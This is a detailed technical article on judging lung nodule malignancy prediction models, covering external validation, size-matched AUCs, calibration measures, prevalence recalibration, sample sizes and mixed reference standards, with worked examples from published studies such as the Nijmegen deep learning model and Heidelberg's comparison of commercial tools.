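If the observed AUC in the clinic is also about 0.75, case mix explains the drop. If it is 0.60, the model has also failed in some other way, for instance because spiculation indicates cancer less strongly than it did in the training data. Before making this comparison, researchers may shift all the predicted risks to match the clinic's overall cancer rate. They should not recalibrate any further, because full recalibration to the new outcomes would make the expected and observed AUCs agree automatically.

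This check needs each patient's predicted risk and diagnosis. If researchers also had nodule size, nodule type and smoking history, they could weight the original patients to resemble the new ones and recalculate the AUC. They could also train a new model on the new cohort with the same inputs. If the new model does much better than the old one on patients left out of its training, the old model was missing information in the data.

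Li and colleagues report no expected AUCs, but they calculated AUCs separately for small-cell lung cancer, a fast-growing type, and for all other lung cancers. In the NLST, Sybil had an AUC of 0.728 for small-cell cancer and 0.899 for the other cancers. Its overall AUC would therefore be lower in a cohort with more small-cell cancers. But in the Vanderbilt incidental cohort, Sybil's AUC was 0.701 for both groups, so a different mix of cancer types cannot explain most of the drop from the NLST.

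In DECAMP, TDViT reached 0.823 and Sybil 0.606 on the same patients. The nodules could evidently be classified, and Sybil probably did badly because it could not use the earlier scans. In the biopsy cohort, all four models did badly, which is consistent with the nodules being hard to classify. It would have been useful to compare the models with experienced radiologists reading the same scans.

### What an AUC above 0.75 proves

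Li and colleagues included only models they considered validated, meaning those with an AUC above 0.75 in one separate cohort. They used this rule to choose models for the study and did not propose it as a standard for clinical use. Their own results show that meeting such a rule establishes little.

Of the 47 AUCs, 25 are above 0.75. Every model exceeds that threshold in at least one cohort, but only TDViT and DLS do so in every cohort where they ran. DLS ran only in screening cohorts, and neither ran on biopsied nodules. With 0.75 as the pass mark, developers who tested only in the Pittsburgh cohort would have validated all five models that could run there, including the weakest, while those who tested only in the biopsy cohort would have validated none.

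The rule also doesn't account for uncertainty. Liao's network passes with 0.751 in the first NLST cohort, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. If researchers select models because of one good result, some of those results will have been due to luck, so we should expect a decline in later tests even if the setting stays the same.

A comparison with a simple model on the same patients would be more useful than a fixed minimum. Sybil's 0.889 in Pittsburgh was only slightly higher than Brock's 0.885. Li and colleagues also recommend judging a model against others in the same cohort. In the Radiological Society of North America's news article *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li adds that models need testing at several institutions and in different clinical settings.

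*Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025) proposes software that selects a risk model to suit the patient's cohort. For biopsied nodules, none of the four models tested here would be a good choice.

### Pooled results by setting

Meta-analyses combine more studies but have less control over the differences between them. AuntMinnie's *AI detects lung cancer nodules well but shows low specificity* covers a June 2026 meta-analysis by Asmara and colleagues of 21 studies and 7,454 nodules. All the studies used pathology, at least two years of follow-up, or both as the reference standard. Pooled sensitivity was 88%, specificity 75% and AUC 0.89.

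Asmara and colleagues call the difference between screening and symptomatic patients an important gap in knowledge. The figures in AuntMinnie's article combine all settings, and 15 of the 21 studies used patients outside screening. Cancer prevalence ranged from 5.7% to 91.5%. The researchers suggest that AI may help rule out cancer. However, at the pooled accuracy, a patient with a benign result would still have a cancer risk of about 1% at the lowest prevalence and 63% at the highest.

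An earlier meta-analysis, *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules* (Wulaningsih, Villamaria and colleagues, 2024), separates the settings. It pooled 17 studies that had tested deep-learning models on outside data.

| Nodules | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening-detected | 84% (76 to 90%) | 84% (78 to 89%) |
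| Incidental | 90% (77 to 96%) | 70% (55 to 81%) |

Lower thresholds for incidental nodules could also produce this pattern. Thresholds varied widely, and Wulaningsih and colleagues think this was the main reason results differed between studies. The review also gives a pooled AUC of 0.74 for incidental nodules, which is hard to reconcile with the table because a normally shaped ROC curve through 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has an area of at least 0.80.

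The review rated the risk of bias from patient selection as unclear in nine of the 17 studies. One of its authors works for Optellum, which sells a nodule classifier. The review is reasonable evidence that specificity may be lower outside screening, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Describing a cohort

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own patients only if the study describes its cohort in enough detail. Dividing nodules into screening and incidental can be too coarse. NICE's assessment of AI software for lung nodules distinguishes people scanned because of symptoms, for an unrelated reason, for screening, or to monitor a known nodule. The table shows why each detail about the cohort matters, with examples from Li and colleagues' study.

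| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Setting | It determines who had a scan and which nodules doctors had already ruled out. |
| Eligibility | DECAMP's matching by size put models that rely on diameter at a disadvantage. |
| Dates | The cohorts span 2002 to 2021, and scanners and care changed in that time. |
| Sites | Four of the nine cohorts came wholly or partly from Vanderbilt, so they are not independent tests of a new location. |
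| Exclusions at each step | The researchers removed 713 scans of poor quality, which a hospital would still have to interpret. |
| Age and sex | The article lists only 23% of DECAMP's patients as men, which is surprising for a military cohort and worth checking. |
| Smoking | The share who had never smoked ranged from none to 24%. |
| Ethnicity | The article's table of patient characteristics omits it. |
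| Earlier cancer | It makes metastases more likely, and one cohort counted them as lung cancer. |
| Scanner and settings | Average slice thickness ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 millimetres. |
| Prevalence | It ranged from 3% to 65% and affects predictive values directly. |

### Differences between patient groups

A model can perform well on average but poorly in one group of patients. Li and colleagues compared types of cancer but did not report separate AUCs for men and women, smokers and non-smokers, or ethnic groups.

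*Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) did examine such groups. Its nodule software had an AUC of 0.945 in an independent cohort of 91 patients with cancer and 182 without, and performed similarly across ages, sexes, scanner manufacturers and slice thicknesses. If half of these patients were women, each sex would have about 45 cancers, enough to reveal a large difference in AUC but not one of 0.05. The software performed worse on European cases, all from a screening campaign for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which damages the lungs and is common among smokers. The researchers attribute this to the disease, but the country and scanning practice also differed.

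There is less evidence on ethnicity. *Development of a miRNA-Based Model for Lung Cancer Detection* notes that researchers have validated the Brock and Mayo models mainly in heavy smokers, most of them white, and that the models' accuracy in Asian people and non-smokers is uncertain. By contrast, 17 of the 21 deep learning studies in Asmara and colleagues' meta-analysis involved Asian populations. Wulaningsih and colleagues found no clear effect of geography, but continent is a poor proxy for patients' ethnicity, and the studies also differed in software and thresholds.

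The clearest differences come from models used earlier, to decide who should be screened. Wong (2026), in *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations*, describes a comparison of 16 such models, all of which underestimated the risk of lung cancer in non-Hispanic Black participants. Most also underestimated it in non-Hispanic White participants. These models do not assess nodules, so the result does not show that nodule classifiers have the same fault. But if a screening programme uses a model that underestimates a group's risk, it may scan too few people from that group, leaving fewer of their cancers for testing a classifier.

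## One model tested twice: nodule size and the accuracy of predicted risk

In DECAMP, where researchers matched malignant and benign nodules by size, the Mayo model did little better than chance. A team at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen tested its own deep learning model with the same kind of matching, first in screening participants and then in patients with incidental nodules. The second study also compared the model's predicted risks with actual cancer rates and found the predictions far too high.

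Venkadesh, Setio and colleagues presented the model in 2021, in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*. They trained it on 16,077 NLST nodules, 1,249 (7.8%) of them malignant. The model analyses a 5-centimetre cube of lung around the nodule and returns a risk of malignancy from 0 to 100%.

In its first outside test, on 883 nodules from the Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial, the model had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the Brock model. The researchers also assembled two smaller test sets with 59 cancers each. According to HealthDay's *AI Algorithm Helps Evaluate Pulmonary Nodules Detected on Screening CT* (2021), the AI model's AUC was 0.96 on the set with randomly chosen benign nodules and 0.86 on the set with benign nodules similar in size to the cancers.

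### Three European screening trials

Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues pooled the first scans from the Danish trial, the Italian MILD trial and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial for *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*, published in *Radiology* in September 2025. The 4,146 participants had 7,614 benign and 180 malignant nodules. The test was external because the model had not been trained on these patients, but the model's developers ran the test and had already used the Danish trial's data in 2021.

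The table compares the model's AUC with that of Brock, which the article calls PanCan.

| Nodules | Cancers included | Deep learning model | Brock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | found within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All sizes | found within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All sizes | found at any time in the trial | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 15 mm | found within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 to 15 mm | found within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
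| 5 to 15 mm | found at any time in the trial | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Size-matched | found at any time in the trial | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Across all sizes, the two models performed almost equally, and only the two-year difference was statistically significant. The model's advantage was clearer among the 129 malignant and 2,086 benign nodules of 5 to 15 millimetres, where all three differences were significant. These nodules matter most because they often lead to another scan within months. Both models did worse when the analysis included later cancers, some of which may have looked harmless on the first scan.

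The deep learning model could classify 68.1% of benign nodules as low-risk without missing any cancer found within a year, compared with 47.4% for Brock. Radboudumc's *AI supports lung cancer screening* specifies that this result is for nodules of 5 to 15 millimetres. The share of benign nodules raising a false alarm fell from 52.6% with Brock to 31.9% with the deep learning model, a relative reduction of 39%. If the percentages refer to the 2,086 benign nodules, about 430 fewer would have raised a false alarm.

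A hospital should not expect to find every cancer at that threshold. The researchers could set it only after they knew the diagnoses, as with the fitted cut-offs in Mainz, and it depends entirely on the lowest-scoring cancer. A cancer in another cohort may well score lower. Even if all 129 cancers in this group had been diagnosed within a year, the result would be compatible with missing up to 2.3% of future cancers (the upper 95% limit), and with fewer cancers the limit is higher. The comparison between 68% and 47% is also fragile, because one unusual cancer could change either figure a lot.

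### Why diameter alone goes a long way

Cancers grow, whereas many harmless nodules, such as small lymph nodes and old granulomas, stay small. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* reports that cancers in the Danish trial were typically 15 millimetres in diameter when radiologists first marked them. *An Integrated Nomogram Combining Deep Learning and Radiomics for Predicting Malignancy* puts the risk of cancer at under 1% for nodules below 6 millimetres and at 8 to 64% for those between 6 and 20 millimetres.

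Landy, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of a Deep Learning Model for Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Images*, give enough detail to work out how well size alone ranks nodules. They studied 10,831 NLST scans that showed a solid nodule but had not led to a cancer diagnosis by the next yearly scan. That next scan led to a diagnosis in 195 cases. The table leaves out 33 scans with no recorded nodule size, one of them from a patient with cancer.

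| Largest nodule | Cancer at the next scan | No cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 mm | 22 | 3,808 | 0.6% |
| 6 to 7 mm | 39 | 3,290 | 1.2% |
| 8 to 10 mm | 47 | 1,976 | 2.3% |
| 11 to 13 mm | 41 | 664 | 5.8% |
| 14 mm or more | 45 | 866 | 4.9% |

Suppose a program scores scans only by which of these five rows they belong to, with larger nodules scoring higher. Each of the 47 cancers in the third row then outranks the 7,098 benign scans in the two rows above and ties with the 1,976 in its own row. Across all pairs of a cancer and a benign scan, counting ties as half, size alone gives an AUC of 0.72. The AUC would probably be even higher in an ordinary screening cohort, because Landy and colleagues left out cancers diagnosed soon after the first scan, many of which would have been large.

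### What size matching reveals and what it distorts

For the size-matched test, Antonissen and colleagues compared all 180 cancers with 360 benign nodules of similar size. Brock's AUC fell from 0.93 in the full cohort to 0.60, so most of its success in that cohort came from diameter or features correlated with it. The deep learning model's AUC also fell considerably, from 0.94 to 0.79, but the model had clearly learned something from the scans besides size.

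RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) describes three nodules for which the deep learning model and Brock gave risks on opposite sides of the British guideline's 10% threshold for PET-CT. The deep learning model gave a 9.7 mm cancer a risk of 32.3%, compared with 3.2% from Brock. It gave a 6.8 mm cancer a risk of 15.9%, compared with 1.2%, and a 19 mm benign nodule a risk of 4.7%, compared with 32.7%. Using Brock, doctors would have sent only the patient with the benign nodule for a PET-CT. The researchers picked these cases because their model did better on them, so the cases show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

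Doctors know how large a nodule is, and it is right for a model to use that information too, so a size-matched AUC is no truer a measure of performance than the AUC from the full cohort. Matching also fills the test set with unusually large benign nodules, because most benign nodules are too small to match a cancer in size. These large ones may be scars or infections that also look more like cancer in other ways. The AUC then depends on which large benign nodules were available, which may be one reason the same model reached 0.86 in the Danish size-matched set and 0.79 in the pooled one.

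Matching also raised the prevalence of malignancy from 2.3% of nodules in the full cohort to a third in the matched set, so researchers cannot use the matched set to estimate predictive values or assess calibration. Other differences remain, such as location in the lung, unless researchers match for those too.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by calculating a separate AUC for each size band. Landy and colleagues did this for a score from Optellum's classifier. Its AUC was 0.87 overall and between 0.73 and 0.86 within the five bands, and was lowest for the smallest nodules. A statistical model that used risk factors and a description of the nodule had an AUC of 0.79 overall and between 0.65 and 0.74 within the bands. Nodules within a band still differ slightly in size, so this method is less strict than matching, but it keeps every nodule in the analysis and shows at which sizes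 a model is weak.

### The same model on incidental nodules

*Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation* (Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues, 2025) tested the model at a Dutch university hospital. The team used solid and part-solid nodules of 5 to 15 millimetres on scans taken for many different reasons, about half of them with contrast dye. They used the national cancer registry to identify patients who had stage 1 lung cancer between 2010 and 2019. To find benign nodules, they ran language software over radiology reports from 2016 and 2017, and an experienced radiologist checked the scans. Each nodule needed a tissue diagnosis or at least two years of follow-up. The team excluded obviously benign nodules and patients with an earlier cancer or more than ten nodules.

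This left 49 malignant and 359 benign nodules. The deep learning model had an AUC of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.93) and Brock had an AUC of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The article calls the two equivalent, but 49 cancers are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

Size again explains much of the result. The median diameter was 11.4 millimetres for malignant nodules and 6.4 for benign ones, and three-quarters of the malignant nodules were larger than three-quarters of the benign ones. A rough calculation from the published quartiles gives an AUC of at least 0.8 for diameter alone. Brock scores ranked the nodules in nearly the same order as diameter did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is an identical order. The correlation between diameter and the deep learning model's scores was 0.52.

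Dinnessen and colleagues then matched the 47 solid malignant nodules with 47 solid benign ones, giving median diameters of 11.4 and 11.2 millimetres. The deep learning model's AUC fell to 0.78 (0.69 to 0.88) and Brock's to 0.58 (0.46 to 0.69), almost the same as in the screening trials. Nobody had recorded spiculation, so the researchers used a version of Brock without it. This put Brock at a disadvantage, because spiculation could be one of the few clues left among nodules of equal size. But Brock included spiculation in the screening trials and still reached only 0.60, so leaving it out probably made little difference.

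Comparing the models at a threshold is more practical for a doctor who follows the British guideline. At 10%, Brock flagged 24 of the 49 cancers, a sensitivity of 0.49, with a specificity of 0.92. The deep learning model reached the same specificity at a threshold of 17%, where it flagged 28 cancers, a sensitivity of 0.57. Four extra cancers are too few to establish that the deep learning model is better, especially since the researchers found the 17% threshold using the same nodules.

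Like the deep learning model, Brock overestimated the risk for nodules of this size, although Dinnessen and colleagues checked only the deep learning model's calibration. In the records of two Dutch hospitals, including the one in the study, 68 of 6,301 such nodules (1.1%) were stage 1 lung cancers. At that prevalence, only about 6% of the nodules to which Brock gave a risk of 10% or more would be malignant.

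### Measuring whether the risks are right

A model that ranks patients well can still do harm if its predicted risks are wrong. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two British models that predict the risk of heart attack and stroke over ten years. In a test on two million patients, Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, doctors using Framingham would have treated 206 of every 1,000 men, compared with 110 using QRISK2.

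The simplest check is the ratio of observed to expected events, or O:E ratio. The expected number is the sum of all predicted risks:

O:E ratio = number of cancers / sum of predicted risks

A ratio of 1 means the risks are right on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high. For the five fictitious nodules in the opening example, the ratio was 1 with the original scores and 2 with the halved ones.

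In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this and the other measures with ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its predicted risks for 894 women added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 of them had cancer, an O:E ratio of 1.23. The model ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but underestimated their risk.

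The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the scale of log odds. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Researchers fit a logistic regression with a single unknown number, a:

logit(actual risk) = a + logit(predicted risk)

The intercept a should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. For ADNEX it was 0.81, so the women's actual odds of cancer were about 2.2 (e^0.81) times as high as the model predicted.

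A model can be right on average and still wrong for nearly everyone, for instance if its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. The calibration slope detects this. It is the number b in a second regression:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The slope should be 1. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% has an actual risk of 75%, and one with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of 25%. A slope below 1 is typical of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data and its predictions are too extreme as a result. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so its predicted risks had about the right spread but were too low.

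Both regressions assume that the error follows a simple pattern, but a calibration plot does not. It plots the observed share of cancers against the predicted risk, so a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. Researchers either sort patients into groups by predicted risk and plot one point per group, or draw a smooth curve through all the patients. Groups are easier to understand, but the plot can change with the choice of group boundaries.

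Dinnessen and colleagues made such a plot for the deep learning model. In their dataset, 12% of the nodules were malignant, because they had collected cancers from ten years and benign nodules from only two. To imitate the real prevalence of 1.1%, they resampled the benign nodules at random until they had 4,406, with each appearing about 12 times on average. The model overestimated the risk at every level. Among nodules with an average predicted risk of 25%, only 5% were malignant.

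The plot is convincing evidence of the direction of the error but weaker evidence of its exact size. The group with predicted risks around 45% contained only eight nodules, and Dinnessen and colleagues warn that repeating nodules magnifies any selection bias. The 1.1% includes only stage 1 cancers and leaves out small tumours that had already spread, so the true risk may be somewhat higher.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with cancer counted as 1 and no cancer as 0:

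Brier score = average of (predicted risk − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. For the five fictitious nodules, the original risk scores have a Brier score of 0.240 and the halved ones 0.252, although their AUCs are identical. Neither result is good. A program that gave every nodule a risk of 40%, the prevalence in this set, would also get 0.240. The original scores do no better than that mainly because they gave benign nodule C a risk of 70%.

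A Brier score needs to be compared with a baseline because it depends heavily on prevalence. If 1.1% of nodules are malignant, a program that gives every nodule a risk of 1.1% has a Brier score of 0.011, which looks excellent even though the program cannot distinguish malignant nodules from benign ones. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that program's, so 0 means the model does no better than the program and 1 means its predictions are perfect. The scaled score is useful for comparing two models on the same patients, but a doctor cannot tell from it whether a predicted risk of 10% is too high or too low.

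### Why a Hosmer–Lemeshow test is weak evidence

Many articles support a claim of good calibration with a Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and compares the observed and expected number of events in each. For a group of n patients with an average predicted risk p, the contribution is

(observed − expected)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

The sum over all groups gives a P value. A small P value indicates that the predictions do not fit, and researchers often take a large one as proof that they do.

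The P value, however, depends on the number of patients as much as on the size of the error. If 15 of 100 nodules in a group with a predicted risk of 10% are malignant, the group contributes 2.8 to the test statistic, which on its own corresponds to a P value of about 0.10. The test does not reject the model, although the actual risk is one and a half times the predicted risk. If the group has 10,000 nodules and 1,100 are malignant, the contribution is 11.1 and the P value is about 0.001. The test now rejects the model, even though the difference between a 10% and an 11% risk would hardly matter to a doctor.

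The P value also does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, and it can change if researchers define the groups differently. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test in both of their articles.

*Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain* shows how the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can mislead. The model predicts pain after keyhole lung surgery. In the validation patients, the test gave a P value of 0.765, and the calibration slope was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.02). The article concludes that calibration was excellent. But a slope of 0.76 suggests that the predictions were too extreme, and the interval runs from very poor to nearly perfect, so the study had too few patients to tell how well the model was calibrated.

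### Recalibrating for a new prevalence

If a model overestimates because cancer is rarer than in its training data, a simple correction may be enough. It shifts the intercept by the difference between the two prevalences, measured in log odds:

new logit = old logit − logit(training prevalence) + logit(local prevalence)

*Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* uses this formula to adapt a model from a cohort in which 46% of the men had significant cancer to one in which about 25% did.

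For the Nijmegen model, the odds of malignancy were 0.0842 in the training data (1,249 malignant to 14,828 benign nodules) and 0.0109 in the local data (68 to 6,233). The ratio of local to training odds is 0.13, so subtracting 2.04 from every logit is the same as multiplying every predicted odds by 0.13.

| Model's risk | Odds | Odds × 0.13 | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
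| 17% | 0.205 | 0.027 | 2.6% |
| 25% | 0.333 | 0.043 | 4.1% |
| 46% | 0.852 | 0.110 | 9.9% |

The nodules with a predicted risk of 25% would now have a risk of 4.1%, close to the 5% in the calibration plot. The lower prevalence therefore accounts for most of the overestimate at this point on the plot. The order of the nodules stays the same, so the AUC remains 0.89.

A hospital that applied the British 10% threshold for PET-CT to the uncorrected scores would in effect refer patients at a risk of 1.4%. To refer them at a true risk of 10%, it would have to set the threshold at a score of 46%. Few nodules in the study scored that high, and none scored above 70%. Recalibration would therefore spare many patients a PET-CT, but it would also leave more cancers under CT surveillance.

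Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a similar correction on 30 medical image classification tasks, none involving CT. They trained neural networks and changed how common each diagnosis was in the test data. Calibration worsened as the test data moved further from an even balance, but the AUC was unaffected. The correction needed only an estimate of the new prevalence, and it adjusted both the level and the spread of the predictions. It kept the calibration error close to zero and, on the two-class tasks, cut the penalty for wrong decisions by an average of 25%. The most common class outnumbered the rarest by at most ten to one in these experiments, whereas the Dutch hospitals had 92 benign nodules for each malignant one.

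Shifting the intercept works only if the model's risks were right for its training population, and if benign nodules look the same in both populations and malignant ones do too. Dinnessen and colleagues doubt the second condition because they suspect that larger nodules in ordinary patients are more often infections, which would make size and shape less informative than in the NLST. The slope would then need correcting too, but one point on a calibration plot is not enough to show whether it does.

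Adjusting for prevalence can even make predicted risks less accurate. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for narrowed heart arteries that was developed in patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck 44% had it, so the formula would have raised every predicted risk. But the model already overestimated risk there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04. Presumably the Innsbruck patients had more risk factors, and the model had already raised their predicted risks too much because of them.

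A hospital that has outcomes for its own patients can estimate the intercept and slope directly instead of relying on a difference in prevalence. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, warns that even this may fail if individual features predict cancer differently in the new setting, and that researchers may then have to re-estimate the model's parts. It also repeats an earlier rule that researchers should measure the original model's performance before changing it. Otherwise readers see only the corrected version, which will look well calibrated on the patients used to correct it.

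Landy and colleagues recalibrated Optellum's score, which estimates whether a nodule is malignant now, to predict a cancer diagnosis at the next yearly scan. The recalibrated risks added up to 196 cancers, and 195 were observed. This close agreement was to be expected because they had fitted the correction to the same scans. Comparing predicted and observed cancers by nodule size is more informative. For nodules of 11 to 13 millimetres, the model predicted 31 cancers and 41 were observed, while for those of 14 millimetres or more it predicted 58 and 45 were observed. The confidence intervals for both size bands include perfect agreement, so these differences could be due to chance.

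### How many cancers a calibration study needs

The number of cancers limits the precision of a calibration study more than the number of nodules does. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) drew repeated samples from a large dataset and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. For a calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.

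Even 200 may not be enough. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated validation studies in *External validation of clinical prediction models* and found that estimating calibration precisely often required more. The required number also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary, because the calibration slope is hard to estimate when most patients have similar risks.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 small validation studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events, and the simulation assumed that the model's predicted risks were exactly right. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the studies.

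Riley and colleagues then calculated that a study of this model would need 149 events to estimate the AUC adequately, 182 for the O:E ratio and 408 for the calibration slope. A study can therefore be large enough to measure discrimination well but much too small to measure calibration. These numbers apply to a common outcome and to the precision they chose, so a study of lung nodules would need its own calculation.

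By these standards, the study by Dinnessen and colleagues has few cancers. Its 49 are enough to detect a fivefold overestimate of risk, but not to estimate the calibration slope or determine whether a recalibrated risk of 4% should be 3% or 6%. The local prevalence is also uncertain. With 68 cancers among 6,301 nodules, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 1.4%.

Collecting more data will be slow. At a prevalence of 1.1%, a study that includes every eligible nodule needs about 18,500 nodules to reach 200 cancers. The two Dutch hospitals recorded their 68 cancers over eight years, so at that rate they would need more than 23 years to reach 200. Pooling data from many hospitals would be faster, but the prevalence may differ between them, and an average could hide a model that overestimates the risk in one hospital and underestimates it in another. Each hospital would still need to compare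 the expected and observed number of cancers among its own patients.

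## Three products in Heidelberg: mixed reference standards and net benefit

To compare expected and observed cancers, a hospital has to decide which nodules count as benign. Pathologists never examine most benign nodules, so researchers often count a nodule as benign if scans show no growth for two years. According to *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, the developers of the Nijmegen model did this.

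In *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, published in June 2026, Oguzhan Tokur and colleagues at Heidelberg University Hospital did the same. They then checked how the AUCs changed when they kept only the nodules with pathology, and calculated net benefit, which weighs the cancers a product finds against its false alarms.

### The patients and the products

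Of 1,138 people who had a chest CT between 2015 and 2024, the researchers included 374. They studied one nodule per patient, the largest or most suspicious, if it measured 5 to 30 millimetres. They left out pure ground-glass and calcified nodules because Optellum's software does not accept them.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 189 | 185 |
| Diagnosis from pathology | 189 | 40 |
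| Diagnosis from at least two years of follow-up | 0 | 145 |
| Mean diameter | 15 mm | 9 mm |
| Part-solid nodules | 9 | 6 |
| Scans with contrast dye | 51% | 21% |

The three products were AI-Rad Companion from Siemens, Aview LCS from Coreline and Virtual Nodule Clinic from Optellum. AI-Rad Companion finds and measures nodules but does not assess malignancy, so only the other two could be compared on malignancy assessment. Aview assigns a Lung-RADS category based on the nodule's measurements. Virtual Nodule Clinic uses a neural network to give a malignancy score. Tokur and colleagues also worked out a Lung-RADS category from the nodule size and type in each patient's original radiology report.

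| | AUC | Malignant nodules flagged | Benign nodules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports, Lung-RADS | 0.76 | 180 of 189 (95%) | 109 of 185 (59%) |
| Aview, Lung-RADS | 0.77 | 179 of 189 (95%) | 94 of 185 (51%) |
| Optellum, score above 7 | 0.89 | 143 of 189 (76%) | 21 of 185 (11%) |

The article gives the Lung-RADS cut-off as ">4A", but the researchers probably counted 4A as high risk too. The cancers averaged 15 millimetres, the size at which category 4B begins for solid nodules, so a cut-off above 4A would have flagged only about half of them, but 95% were flagged. The counts fit a cut-off of 8 millimetres, where category 4A begins. The first two rows therefore show, in effect, how well a simple size rule works.

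Diameter alone would probably have done better than the Lung-RADS categories. If nodule sizes are roughly normally distributed, the published means and standard deviations imply an AUC of about 0.85 for diameter. Optellum's AUC of 0.89 is therefore a large improvement on Lung-RADS but a much smaller one on measured diameter.

Aview failed to detect about 14 of the 374 nodules, yet the results include a category from Aview for every patient, and the article does not explain where the categories for the undetected nodules came from. The article also gives two totals for scans with contrast dye, 107 and 131. Contrast matters because it was much more common in patients with cancer and can change how dense a nodule looks. However, Optellum's product had the highest net benefit at most thresholds both with and without contrast.

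### What happened when only pathology counted

De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish two ways a reference standard can be incomplete. In partial verification, some patients never have the reference test. In differential verification, researchers confirm some diagnoses with one reference test and the rest with another, then analyse them together as if the tests were interchangeable. The Heidelberg study used differential verification, because 78% of the benign diagnoses rested on follow-up while every malignant one rested on pathology.

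When Tokur and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 229 nodules with pathology, Optellum's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.74 and Aview's from 0.77 to 0.59. All the cancers stayed in the analysis, so the fall must come from removing the 145 benign nodules with follow-up. The AUC for those 145 follows from the others, because the overall AUC is an average of the AUCs for the two benign groups, weighted by their size:

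0.89 = (40 × 0.74 + 145 × AUC for followed nodules) / 185

| Benign nodules compared with the 189 cancers | Optellum | Aview |
|---|---|---|
| All 185 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 40 with pathology | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 145 with follow-up (calculated) | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The pathology figures are uncertain because they include only 40 benign nodules. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.67 to 0.81 for Optellum and 0.50 to 0.68 for Aview, so Aview may have done no better than chance. The gap between the two benign groups is still too large to be random variation.

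The most likely explanation is that doctors had chosen nodules for biopsy or surgery because they looked suspicious, as in Mainz. The benign nodules left to follow-up were probably smaller and smoother, and so easier to tell from a 15-millimetre cancer. Tokur and colleagues suggest that this selection could be a main reason the AUCs were lower in Mainz, where every nodule had pathology. Their own pathology-only results support this.

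The two reference standards can also define cancer differently. De Groot and colleagues give the example of appendicitis, where a pathologist may find inflamed cells in an appendix that would have recovered without surgery, while follow-up would have classified the same patient as healthy. Early lung adenocarcinoma raises the same problem. A study may count a slow-growing in situ lesion as malignant if a surgeon removes it, but counts it as benign if the patient stays under surveillance and the lesion does not change for two years.

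### Why neither AUC is the true one

The AUC of 0.74 measures how well the score separates cancers from benign nodules only among nodules that doctors have already decided to biopsy or operate on. This may be useful to a lung specialist who is considering a biopsy. It is too pessimistic for a radiologist who has just found a nodule, because it leaves out most of the benign nodules that the radiologist will see.

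The AUC of 0.89 depends on the share of benign nodules that were confirmed by pathology, which was 22% in Heidelberg. If the share had been 5%, the same scores would have given an AUC of about 0.92. That figure would not necessarily be closer to the truth, because the cancers were also unusual. The study used the last CT before each cancer diagnosis, by which time some of the tumours had presumably grown enough to raise suspicion. Software meant to help when a nodule first appears has to recognise the same tumours earlier, when they are smaller.

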